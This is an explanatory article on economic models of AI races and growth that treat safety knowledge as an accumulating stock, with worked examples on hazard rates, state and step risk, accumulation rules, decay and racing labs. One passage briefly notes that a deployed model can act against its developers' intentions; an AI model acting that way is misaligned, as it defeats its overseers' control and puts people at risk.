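# Safety Knowledge as a Growing Stock in Models of AI Races and Economic Growth

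## What is a stock of safety knowledge?

Safety knowledge is what people have learned from research into how to keep a technology from causing a disaster. For artificial intelligence, it includes ways to give systems the goals their developers intend, to see what happens inside them, and to test them. Some economists model this knowledge as a stock, meaning that findings add up, last, and make later systems safer or make safety cheaper to achieve. The models cover a single planner, a single regulated lab, or several competing labs. Much of the interest is in whether the pressure on competing labs to race eases as the stock grows.

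A stock of safety knowledge is accumulated knowledge that can make later AI systems safer, whereas a flow of safety effort protects only the system it is spent on. If engineers spend a week finding and fixing faults in a new AI model, they make that model safer, but the next model will need its own week of work. If they also develop a better method for finding faults, every later model benefits, and the method becomes part of the stock. Most real safety work produces some of both, so a modeller has to decide which part to include.

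*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models safety as a flow. A planner decides at every moment how much consumption to give up to lower the danger at that moment. The danger is proportional to the fraction of possible consumption that society takes, raised to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, giving up a tenth of consumption cuts the danger by 19 percent, but the danger returns in full as soon as the sacrifice stops. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models safety knowledge as a stock. In its numerical scenario, a month of safety research at a lab's usual effort removes 8.3 percent of the danger at every later date, even if the lab does no research the next month.

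The difference between a stock and a flow is one of degree, since knowledge that loses its value fast enough is effectively a flow. Gan also runs cases in which half of the knowledge loses its value as the technology advances, because methods that worked on weak models fail on strong ones.

The idea draws on growth theory and the economics of environmental catastrophe. Growth theorists, among them Romer in 1990 and Jones in 1995, describe research as adding to a stock of ideas that is not depleted by use. In later growth models, research can build protective technology as well as productive technology. The economics of environmental catastrophe, in a line of papers from Cropper in 1976 to Polasky and colleagues in 2011, studies disasters whose probability depends on a stock that a planner controls, such as accumulated pollution, and a larger stock usually means more danger. Gan adds a second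 stock, safety knowledge, which reduces the danger as it grows. A lab builds it with the same computing power ("compute") that it needs to make its models more capable.

### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout that period is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

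If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. If safety research had halved the hazard before the year began, the cumulative hazard would be 0.06 and the probability about 6 percent.

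With small numbers like these, halving the hazard roughly halves the probability, but halving a large hazard reduces the probability by less than half. Gan borrows an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent over the takeoff period, meaning the months from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. (The 75 percent is a judgment, and other forecasters give much lower figures.) This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Halving the hazard once lowers the probability to 50 percent, and halving it again lowers it to 29 percent. Modellers therefore work with hazard and convert to probability at the end, because a given amount of knowledge always removes the same fraction of the hazard, while its effect on the probability depends on the initial hazard.

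At a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a month, the probability of survival is about 30 percent after ten years and about a quarter of one percent after fifty. Civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard stays finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a society that froze its technology at today's level, with today's hazard rate, would be certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually.

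### State risk and step risk

A society can face risk from staying at its current level of technology or from advancing to a new one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates for as long as a society stays at a given level. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. The longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely one is to hit. Step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, comes with each advance to a new level. AI poses both kinds, because a model in use can act against its developers' intentions on any day, and a stronger model has properties that nobody knows until someone has trained it.

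The effect of slowing down depends on the kind of risk. Suppose that running today's models carries a hazard of 1 percent a month (state risk), and that advancing to the next generation carries a one-off hazard of 6 percent (step risk). A lab that waits twelve months before advancing takes on a cumulative hazard of 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18. If it waits twenty-four months, the total is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. The second year of waiting adds 0.12 of hazard with no safety benefit. Gan derives the general result that, with no pauses and no safety knowledge, a slower path adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A complete halt prevents step risk while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous.

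In this accounting, delay helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If the extra year of research halves the step's hazard just as the year ends, the total risk for the longer wait is 0.24 plus half of the step's original hazard. That is lower than the total for the shorter wait only if the step's original hazard is more than 24 percent. The 6 percent step was therefore too small to justify another year of preparation, but a 30 percent step would justify it.

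The claim that step risk does not depend on speed assumes that running many dangerous experiments at once is no worse than running them one after another, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out. If simultaneous experiments are worse, slowing down lowers step risk too. State risk also includes dangers unrelated to the technology in question. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a step risk and notes that postponing it leaves humanity exposed for longer to natural disasters and to other risky technologies.

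Some models avoid the problem by assuming that a standstill is perfectly safe. In a later edition of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) objected that a standstill cannot be perfectly safe once any risky technology exists. No one knows how much of AI's danger is state risk and how much is step risk, and Gan assumes an even split.

### Three places for the stock in the equations

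A model has to specify what safety knowledge affects. In the literature, a larger stock scales down the hazard, lowers the cost of safety, or raises the level of capability that is safe.

**Scaling the hazard.** Gan writes the hazard rate as

hazard = [h + k × pace] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, pace is the speed at which capability grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard, and adding another 0.69 halves it again. In Gan's scenario the last and most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the regulator's limit if the lab had learned nothing, and closing that gap takes 4.05 units of knowledge, or about 5.8 halvings.

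In this equation, knowledge cuts state risk and step risk in the same proportion and never brings either to zero. A unit of S is whatever amount of knowledge cuts the hazard by a given fraction, so nobody can measure S by counting papers or researchers. Gan concedes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

**Lowering the safety tax.** The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a burden of computation and time that slows development. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put it into a formula:

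safety = A × C^α × p^(−θ)

Here C is the compute a developer spends on safety, p is the system's performance, A is the productivity of safety spending, α measures how well safety scales with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The tax is heavy when θ is high and small or absent when θ is low or negative, as when customers refuse to buy an unsafe self-driving car.

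Solving for C shows how better knowledge reduces the compute needed for a given level of safety. If α is one half, as in the paper's illustration, doubling A cuts that compute to a quarter. The model has a flow of safety spending but no stock of knowledge that grows, because A is constant and each developer chooses its spending only once. Letting A rise as findings accumulate would add such a stock. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a related idea, in which a firm that collects more data for safety training bears a smaller cost from its model's remaining errors.

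When the safety tax falls, a developer can add more protection, or keep the same protection and use the savings to move faster.

**Raising the safe level.** Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use a threshold X that moves up at a steady speed g:

hazard = 0 if capability ≤ X, and positive above it, with X = X₀ + g × t

Here t is time, and X is the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. When a firm's capability is above the threshold, the hazard never falls as the gap between them widens, and it may jump as soon as the firm crosses the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh set the fastest possible speed of development to 1 and g somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose g is 0.5, so safety moves half as fast as full-speed development. A firm that starts at the threshold and races for three months gains 3 units of capability while the threshold rises by 1.5,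 which leaves the firm 1.5 units above it. The firm must then pause for three months before it is safe again, and its existing models remain dangerous during the pause.

This version differs from Gan's in two ways. A firm that stays at or below the threshold runs no risk. The threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so nobody in the model adds to the stock.

### Races, equilibria and externalities

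The equations so far could describe one careful planner, but when there are several labs, each has to guess what the others will do. In what follows, racing means developing AI faster than the labs would jointly choose, because each wants to be ahead. A single lab with no rivals might also hurry, but that would not be racing.

Economists predict what rivals will do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices, one per lab, from which no lab gains by departing alone. An equilibrium can be bad for every lab in it. All the labs may prefer that everyone go slowly, yet each may gain by speeding up while the others hold back. In that case, going slowly is not an equilibrium, and racing may be one. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, therefore trace the danger to market structure, resources and institutions as well as technical facts, since all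 of these affect how labs divide their effort between speed and safety. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so knowing the technology is not enough to predict what the firms will do.

A world in which all labs go slowly tends not to last because of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy three equal labs. A lab that speeds up gets the whole advantage of arriving sooner, but it counts only its own loss from the added danger. That loss is a third of the labs' combined loss and a far smaller part of everyone's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calls this the hazard externality.

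Safety knowledge also has an externality, a positive one, because a lab that pays for a finding cannot easily keep others from using it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with large upfront research costs, probably lead to too little exploratory safety research. If both externalities are real, competing labs will tend to develop AI too quickly and learn too little about safety.

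As safety findings accumulate, every lab faces less danger, but this also gives labs a reason to go faster. In Gan's model of three racing labs, more productive safety research leads the labs to speed up, which offsets part of the added protection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, although it never rules out a race entirely. Some of this disagreement comes from the models' assumptions. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research effort for the whole period and faces a hazard that knowledge reduces but never eliminates. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond to each other at every moment and have a safe point at which they can wait.

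## How does safety knowledge grow in the models?

Any model with a stock of safety knowledge needs an accumulation rule, an equation for how fast the stock grows. Some modellers take theirs from growth theory, and others start from how a lab divides its compute. Rules that predict similar growth over the first year can differ by decades in their predictions of how long it takes to make a dangerous technology safe. Most of the difference depends on whether each new piece of protection is as easy to find as the last, and whether old protection keeps working.

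### Researchers and the existing stock

The 2019 draft of the paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, has a stock of safety ideas, B, where the 2024 edition has only a flow of safety effort. Scientists work either on productive ideas or on safety ideas, and the stock of safety ideas grows according to

growth of B per year = R^λ × B^φ

where R is the number of scientists working on safety. The form comes from growth theory, and the two exponents do most of the work.

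The exponent λ determines how much research output rises when more people do research at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many findings in a year. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, considers a value below 1 more natural because some researchers will duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 41 percent.

The exponent φ describes how past findings affect present research. It is positive if earlier findings make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. It is negative if the easiest findings come first and later ones are harder to make. Because φ combines both effects, a value of zero can mean that they cancel out.

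To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides of the equation by B:

growth rate of B = R^λ ÷ B^(1−φ)

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λ × n, and the bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of B. The growth rate of B can be steady only if top and bottom grow equally fast, which gives

long-run growth rate of B = λn ÷ (1 − φ)

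If φ is below 1, the stock's growth approaches this rate from any starting point. When B grows faster than this, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator, so growth slows down. The reverse happens when B grows more slowly. If λ is 1 and the research force grows by 1 percent a year, this rate is half a percent a year when φ is −1, 1 percent when φ is 0, and 2 percent when φ is one half.

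The fraction of scientists who work on safety does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect the long-run growth rate. Permanently doubling the number of safety researchers eventually makes the stock larger than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(λ/(1−φ)), which is 4 if λ is 1 and φ is one half, but the growth rate returns to its earlier value. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate falls toward zero, though the stock still grows without limit.

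At φ = 1 the B on the right-hand side cancels, and the growth rate is R^λ. A constant number of researchers then produces exponential growth, and a growing number makes the growth rate keep rising. Romer's 1990 model has this form. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that its prediction conflicts with the record of industrialised economies, and proposed a modified version in which long-run growth depends on factors such as the population growth rate. For safety, φ = 1 is the hopeful case, since a constant number of researchers would be enough to keep the stock growing exponentially.

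If φ is above 1, the equation makes the stock infinite in a finite time. With φ = 1.5, a constant number of researchers, and a stock that starts out growing by 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 29 years, the next 21 and the one after that 15, and the stock is infinite after 100 years. This is not a believable forecast. Aschenbrenner assumes that φ is below 1 for both kinds of research.

### From the stock to the hazard rate

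In Aschenbrenner's draft, safety ideas help workers make safety goods, such as pollution controls or secure laboratories. The hazard rate is proportional to

consumption^ε × (safety goods)^(−β)

so ε measures how strongly consumption adds to the danger, and β how strongly safety goods reduce it. If society keeps fixed fractions of its workers and scientists in safety, consumption and safety goods grow at the same rate in the long run. The hazard rate then changes at (ε − β) times that rate.

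Suppose consumption and safety goods both grow by 2 percent a year, with ε at 0.4 and β at 0.6. The hazard rate then falls by 0.4 percent a year and halves every 173 years. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.001 ÷ 0.004 = 0.25, so civilisation has a 78 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If ε and β are swapped, the hazard rate rises by 0.4 percent a year and a catastrophe is eventually certain, even though the stock of safety knowledge grows as fast as before. Long-run safety therefore requires growth in the stock to outweigh the growth in danger.

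The draft also uses the same λ and φ for safety ideas as for productive ones, though there is no strong reason to expect them to be equal. Safety research might be harder to divide among many people, which would lower its λ. Suppose the 2 percent growth comes from 1 percent population growth, a φ of 0, a λ of 1, and output per worker proportional to the stock of ideas. If λ is only one half in safety research, safety goods grow by 1.5 percent a year instead of 2. The hazard rate then falls by just 0.1 percent a year, and the probability of surviving indefinitely drops from 78 to 37 percent.

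### A lab's share of compute

For an AI lab, Gan replaces the number of researchers with the fraction of the lab's compute that goes to safety research:

growth of S per month = σ(F) × y(s), with y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/s₀)

Here F is the capability of the lab's best model. The safety yield σ(F) is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds at the lab's usual effort. The share of compute used for safety research is s, and its usual value, s₀, is 5 percent. The function y equals 1 at the usual share. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns from watching the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so returns diminish quickly.

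At Gan's yield of 0.086 a month, the 0.69 of S that halves the hazard takes 0.69 ÷ 0.086, or about 8 months, to build at the usual share. The yield is a fit to the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk. More compute shortens the wait, though by less than one might hope:

| Share of compute in safety research | Speed of learning, relative to the usual share | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
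| 0 percent | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| 5 percent | 1 | 8.0 |
| 20 percent | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 45 percent | 2 | 4.0 |
| 100 percent | 2.7 | 2.9 |

A lab has to multiply its safety compute by nine to gain safety knowledge twice as fast. Even if it puts all its compute into safety, and so stops serving customers and improving its models, it gains safety knowledge less than three times as fast.

These halvings apply at a fixed capability, but capability grows. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the lab does safety research throughout, yet the hazard rate climbs from about 0.005 a month to 1.20 a month because the models become dangerous faster than the knowledge accumulates. (A sustained rate of 1.20 a month would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within one month.) Gan also considers a yield that rises with capability, since stronger models may be better research tools or better subjects. If the yield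 triples over the takeoff period, the halving time at the usual share falls from 8 months to 2.7.

Under the rule, learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) points out that this differs from the growth models. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a constant 5 percent share is eight times as much compute at the end of an 18-month takeoff period as at the start, but the lab learns no faster. The rule is pessimistic in this respect. If learning depended on the amount, the same 5 percent would produce knowledge nearly twice as fast by the end, and the halving time would be about 4 months.

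The equation's assumption about the difficulty of later findings is optimistic. S does not appear on the right-hand side, so the sixth halving of the hazard takes as much work as the first. The hazard depends on e^(−S), so adding the same amount to S every month makes it fall exponentially. This is a stronger assumption than it may look from an equation in which past findings neither help nor hinder new ones. In the notation of growth theory, where the hazard falls as a power of B, constant effort produces an exponential fall only if φ is 1. Romer used this value, and Jones argued against it for research in general.

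Under Gan's rule, a lab at the usual share takes 47 months to make the 57-fold cut in the hazard that its last model needs. The cut takes much longer if the first halving still takes 8 months but the hazard is inversely proportional to a stock B that follows the growth-theory rule with constant effort. If φ is one half, it takes nearly 11 years. If φ is 0, the second halving takes 16 months, the third takes 32, and the whole cut takes about 38 years.

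Growing effort would make those times much shorter. If compute replaces researchers in the growth-theory formula and doubles every six months, then with λ at one half and φ at 0, the stock doubles and the hazard halves once a year in the long run. The two families of rules can therefore give similar answers while compute is growing fast, but their answers diverge when that growth stops.

### A fixed speed from outside

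In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safe level of capability rises by g every month. In growth theory, this corresponds to φ = 0 with a constant number of researchers working outside the firms. The assumption is reasonable if academics and public institutions produce most safety findings, but it fits poorly if the labs do, because a lab in the model cannot raise g however much it spends.

Under this rule, a firm's long-run safety depends on how fast its capability grows. A firm that starts out safe and never advances faster than g stays safe forever, while one that advances faster on average eventually exceeds the safe level and ends up further above it every year. For example, if capability started at 1 and doubled every year, while the safe level started at 3 and rose by 1 a year, capability would overtake the safe level midway through the third year. Fudenberg and Koh limit how fast firms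 can develop, so their model excludes this kind of runaway growth.

### Knowledge that loses its value

All of these rules let a finding last forever. The simplest way to drop that assumption comes from Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a model of two firms that race for a discovery. In the letters used here, his equation for a firm's stock is

growth of S = u − δ × S

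where u is the knowledge that current research adds and δ is the fraction of the stock that disappears per unit of time. Doraszelski has staff turnover and layoffs in mind, since much of what a firm knows leaves with its people.

Losses from decay grow with the stock until S reaches u ÷ δ, where they equal the new findings and S stops rising. This cap depends heavily on δ. Doraszelski's main examples have a decay rate of 20 percent a year. Combined with Gan's usual 0.086 of new knowledge a month, that gives a cap of about 5.2. The stock could still reach the 4.05 that Gan's last model needs, but it would take 92 months instead of 47. At a decay rate of 5 percent a month, the cap is only 1.7, so the hazard at a given capability never falls below 18 percent of its original level.

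With a decay rate of 5 percent a month, a lab would have to keep 69 percent of its compute in safety research permanently to hold the stock at 4.05. If it stopped this research, the hazard would rise by about a fifth in the first month. Without decay, the stock would stay at 4.05 even if the lab stopped safety research after reaching that level.

The growth-theory rule holds up better under decay. If B decays at a constant rate but the number of researchers keeps growing, B still grows at λn ÷ (1 − φ) in the long run, and decay only makes the stock smaller at each date. The cap applies when research effort is constant or cannot grow indefinitely, as with a share of compute, which can never exceed 100 percent. A negative φ has a different effect from decay. It makes new findings come more slowly as the stock grows, but old findings keep their full value, so the stock has no ceiling.

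Gan lets knowledge decay with progress instead of time:

growth of S = σ(F) × y(s) − d × pace × S

where pace is the speed at which capability grows. With d at 0.69, half of the knowledge from the start of the takeoff period is still useful at the end. A year of research at the usual share adds 1.03 to S. With no decay, this removes 64 percent of the last model's hazard. If half of it fades, it removes 40 percent.

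A pause in development stops decay that comes with progress, but not decay over time. In Gan's version too, the stock has a cap if a lab advances at a constant speed. The cap equals σ(F) × y(s) ÷ (d × pace), so halving the speed doubles it. It would be 2.2 at the average speed of an 18-month takeoff and 4.5 at half that speed. Which kind of decay better describes AI safety is an empirical question, and the answer affects how much a slowdown would help.

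### Patent races with and without memory

Economists faced a similar modelling problem in patent races decades before anyone modelled safety knowledge as a stock. In the early models, by Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum between 1979 and 1982, a firm's chance of making the discovery today depends only on what it spends today. Past research doesn't improve a firm's odds, so neither firm can get ahead, and both spend the same constant amount until one wins.

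Doraszelski adds the stock:

discovery rate = a × (current effort) + b × (stock)^ψ

If b is zero, this is the old model. If b is positive, past research keeps contributing, and the exponent ψ determines whether each extra unit of knowledge is worth less than the last (ψ < 1), the same (ψ = 1), or more (ψ > 1). The equations have no exact solution, so he solved them numerically for 1,458 parameter combinations, half with ψ = 1 and half with ψ = 2. He excluded the few that gave unreliable results.

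When ψ is 1, a firm always spends less on research as its own stock grows, because its old findings remain useful. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. The firm that is behind therefore spends more than the leader, and the gap narrows, though not enough to make the race even. In one example, a firm with a large head start faces a rival that starts from nothing, and the rival's share of the chances of winning rises from 14 to 28 percent over the race. When ψ is 2, knowledge has increasing returns, and a firm may at first spend more as its stock grows and only later spend less. In this case, the laggard outspends the leader at every point in only 13 percent of the parameter combinations.

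Other models give the opposite result. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, study a two-stage race in which the leader works harder than the follower. The evidence is also mixed. Doraszelski cites Khanna on high-end computers and Lerner on disk drives, who both found that firms behind the frontier try to catch up. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a laboratory experiment in which tied players tried hardest, leaders came next, and players who were behind tried least.

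Safety knowledge is only partly like the knowledge in a patent race. A patent racer's knowledge is its own and raises its chance of a prize, whereas safety knowledge lowers a danger that everyone shares. But the pure knowledge effect requires only that past work can substitute for present work. This is true in Gan's equation, where the stock of safety knowledge, S, still protects a lab that has stopped doing safety research. Doraszelski notes that his result relies on adding the effects of past research and current effort. If past research helped only in combination with current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working. The same is true of safety if old methods protect a new model only when someone spends time adapting them.

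### The rules compared

| Rule | How the stock grows | Long-run protection |
|---|---|---|
| Growth theory, φ below 1 | At λn ÷ (1 − φ) a year when researchers grow at rate n; ever more slowly if their number is constant | With fixed shares in safety, the hazard falls toward zero only if safety goods reduce danger more strongly than consumption adds to it (β above ε) |
| Growth theory, φ = 1 | Exponentially with a constant number of researchers | Same condition on β and ε, but protection no longer relies on a growing research force |
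| Growth theory, φ above 1 | To infinity by a finite date | No meaningful forecast |
| Gan, no decay | By a constant amount a month at a constant share of compute | At a given capability, the hazard halves at regular intervals and never reaches zero |
| Fudenberg and Koh | By g a month, whatever the firms do | Complete for a firm that stays at or below the safe level; a firm that keeps advancing faster than g loses it |
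| Decay over time, constant effort | Up to a cap of u ÷ δ | At a given capability, the hazard stops falling at e^(−u/δ) of its original level, and holding it there takes permanent research |
| Gan, decay with progress | Up to a cap that is higher when capability grows more slowly | Better for a slow lab than a fast one; a pause preserves everything learned so far |

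## Why would a richer society put more research into safety?

The rules for how safety knowledge grows take the amount of research as given. Some economists argue that this amount should rise with income. People who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Economists made this argument about pollution before applying it to the survival of civilisation.

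### The environmental Kuznets curve

An environmental Kuznets curve is a path on which pollution rises as a country gets richer and then falls. It is named after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar path for income inequality. In *Economic Growth*, Arrow and colleagues (1995) describe one explanation, that people in poor countries can't afford to put pleasant surroundings ahead of material needs, so they accept pollution as a side effect of growth.

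Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, built a model that produces this curve. In a simplified version, a society could produce an amount A with its dirtiest methods, but it chooses to produce only a fraction z of that by using cleaner, less productive methods. Consumption is then A × z and pollution is A × z².

The choice of z depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ, the curvature of utility. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2. But 1 percent of consumption is also more dollars for a richer person. The utility lost by giving up 1 percent of consumption is therefore proportional to consumption^(1−γ), which shrinks as consumption grows only if γ is above 1.

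A poor society in this model uses the dirtiest methods (z = 1), so its pollution grows in step with output. At some level of output, cleaner methods become worth their cost. If the harm from pollution is proportional to its amount, and potential output then grows eightfold, the best choices are:

| γ | Fraction of potential output produced | Consumption | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 4 times as high | Doubles |
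| 1 | 0.35 | 2.8 times as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | 1/4 | Twice as high | Halves |

Only the society with γ above 1 gets past the peak of the curve.

The evidence for the environmental Kuznets curve is mixed at best. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson tested it on air pollution in cities around the world. Their results varied greatly with the form of the equation and the countries, cities and years sampled, and they found little evidence of the curve for several important pollutants. Stern (2004) notes that most theoretical models can produce an inverted U, but only under particular assumptions and parameter values.

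Where pollution fell, wealth may not have been the cause. In *The Green Solow Model*, Brock and Taylor list other explanations, such as a shift from industry to services and pollution controls that get cheaper with scale. They also object that in Stokey's model, pollution per unit of output starts to fall at the same moment as total pollution, which US data from 1950 to 2001 strongly contradict.

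### The value of staying alive

Wealth has a stronger effect on the demand for safety when the danger is death. A richer person has more to lose by dying and gains less from a little more consumption. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) uses this to ask whether growth should ever stop. His simplest model treats research as Russian roulette, in which almost every new idea raises consumption but a few could kill large numbers of people.

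Suppose a new idea would permanently raise a person's consumption by 10 percent but has a 1 percent chance of killing them. Today, the person values a year of life at five times their annual consumption. If γ is 2, they accept such ideas only until they are about two thirds richer than today. If γ is 1, they accept them until they are about 84 times richer. If γ is 0.5, they accept them however rich they become.

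Jones finds that safety eventually takes priority over growth under many common assumptions about people's preferences, including the case where γ is 1. A later draft of *Life and Growth* presents a fuller model in which some ideas raise consumption and others save lives. The best rate of consumption growth in that model may be well below what is feasible, and in some cases it falls to zero. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI and finds that a planner with γ of 2 or more is cautious about existential risk.

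Greater wealth leads to more safety research only if the catastrophe would kill people. Martin and Pindyck, among others, study catastrophes equivalent to losing some percentage of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that wealth then makes no difference, because people at every income would give up the same fraction of consumption to avoid such a loss.

### Two sectors, each with its own ideas

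Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft applies Jones's approach to the survival of civilisation. People work in one of four jobs. Some make consumption goods and some make safety goods, while scientists add either to a stock of productive ideas, A, or to safety knowledge, B:

consumption = A^α × (workers making consumption goods)

safety goods = B^α × (workers making safety goods)

The exponent α measures how much ideas raise each worker's output. Both stocks grow according to the growth-theory rule, with the same λ and φ. The hazard rate is still proportional to consumption^ε × (safety goods)^(−β).

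In Jones's model, safety spending per person lowers each individual's risk of death. Aschenbrenner makes the hazard depend on totals instead, because nuclear winter depends on the total number of warheads, not the number per person. He also lets consumption raise the hazard, since the technologies behind modern living standards brought most of the new dangers.

If the fraction of people in each job stays fixed, the hazard rate grows at (ε − β) times the growth rate of the totals. Aschenbrenner's illustration uses 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β. With 2 percent growth in the totals, the hazard rate grows 0.2 percent a year. Starting from 0.1 percent a year, it doubles in about 350 years, and the chance of surviving the next thousand years is about 4 percent.

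The hazard stays constant only if ε equals β, and even then a catastrophe comes eventually. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β, because danger seems to have risen over the past century even though spending on safety rose from almost nothing.

### What a planner would do

Fixed fractions are only a benchmark. Aschenbrenner then imagines a planner who divides people among the four jobs to maximise the expected utility of a typical person, counting later years for less than earlier ones. Utility in each year is

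utility = ū + consumption^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where consumption is per person and ū is a constant that makes life worth living. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become. What keeps growing is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which is ū × consumption^(γ−1) − 1 ÷ (γ − 1).

Let V be the value of all the years to come, discounted and also measured in years of consumption. The best division of workers is

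safety workers ÷ consumption workers = (β × hazard × V) ÷ (1 − ε × hazard × V)

The numerator is the benefit of making slightly more safety goods, which lower the hazard and so protect V. The denominator is the benefit of making slightly more consumption goods, minus the harm they do by raising the hazard. A higher hazard or a more valuable future moves workers into safety.

Aschenbrenner sets γ at 1.5, the discount rate at 2 percent and today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, and he values a year of life today at four times annual consumption. If the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent, and each generation expected the value of a year of life to stay as it was, the formula would give:

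| Consumption per person, relative to today | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Share of workers in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 percent |
| 2 | 6.5 | 10 percent |
| 4 | 10 | 15 percent |
| 16 | 22 | 35 percent |
| 64 | 46 | 84 percent |

People in this calculation care more about safety because they are richer, which makes their lives worth more to them relative to consumption. Their patience and altruism do not change. Aschenbrenner estimates that, for people who are already fairly well off, doubling consumption raises concern for safety as much as cutting the discount rate from 2 percent to 1.41 percent if γ is 1.5, or to 1 percent if γ is 2.

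As a society grows richer, it moves more workers into making safety goods. All of them can use each new safety idea, so safety research becomes more valuable and scientists move into it too. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, scientists move later than workers, so growth in safety knowledge speeds up only after a delay. At first, the extra protection comes from wider use of existing methods.

In the long run, the shares of workers and scientists in the consumption sector fall toward zero, yet consumption per person keeps rising. Aschenbrenner explains in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that population growth still increases the number of scientists working on consumption, even as their share shrinks. Their ideas more than make up for the falling share of workers.

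### When the hazard comes down

The formula for dividing workers also shows how wealth lowers the hazard. The product of the hazard and V can never exceed 1 ÷ ε, because beyond that point more consumption would do more harm than good. If γ is above 1, V grows without limit as people get richer. The hazard must therefore fall as fast as V rises, at a long-run rate of (γ − 1) times the growth rate of consumption per person.

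If γ is below 1, V stops growing relative to consumption. If ε also exceeds β, the hazard levels off above zero and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls, but too slowly for civilisation to have a chance of lasting indefinitely.

Even a planner with the right preferences can only shift people into safety until nearly everyone is there. Suppose society does this and holds consumption per person constant. Safety goods per person then grow at q × n, where n is the growth rate of the population and q = αλ ÷ (1 − φ). A growing population also makes everything larger, which by itself changes the hazard at (ε − β) × n. The two effects together give

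growth rate of the hazard = (ε − β) × n − β × q × n

If this is positive, society can't bring the hazard down without making people steadily poorer, until life is no longer worth living. That happens when (ε − β) ÷ β is greater than q. Aschenbrenner's results are therefore:

| Danger relative to protection | Curvature | Hazard under the planner's best plan | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
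| ε below β | Any γ | Falls to zero in the long run, as it would with fixed shares | Above zero |
| ε above β, with (ε − β) ÷ β below q | γ above 1 | Rises, then falls to zero | Above zero |
| ε above β, with (ε − β) ÷ β below q | γ of 1 or less | Levels off above zero, or falls too slowly | Zero |
| (ε − β) ÷ β above q | Any γ | Society cannot contain it | Zero |

With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, (ε − β) ÷ β is one third, so q must be greater than one third. If q is 1 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the hazard can fall by at most 0.2 percent a year. A planner with γ of 1.5 reduces it by about 0.11 percent a year, which halves it roughly every 620 years. Consumption per person then grows by 0.22 percent a year, although 1 percent would be feasible. If ε were 0.7, catastrophe would be unavoidable.

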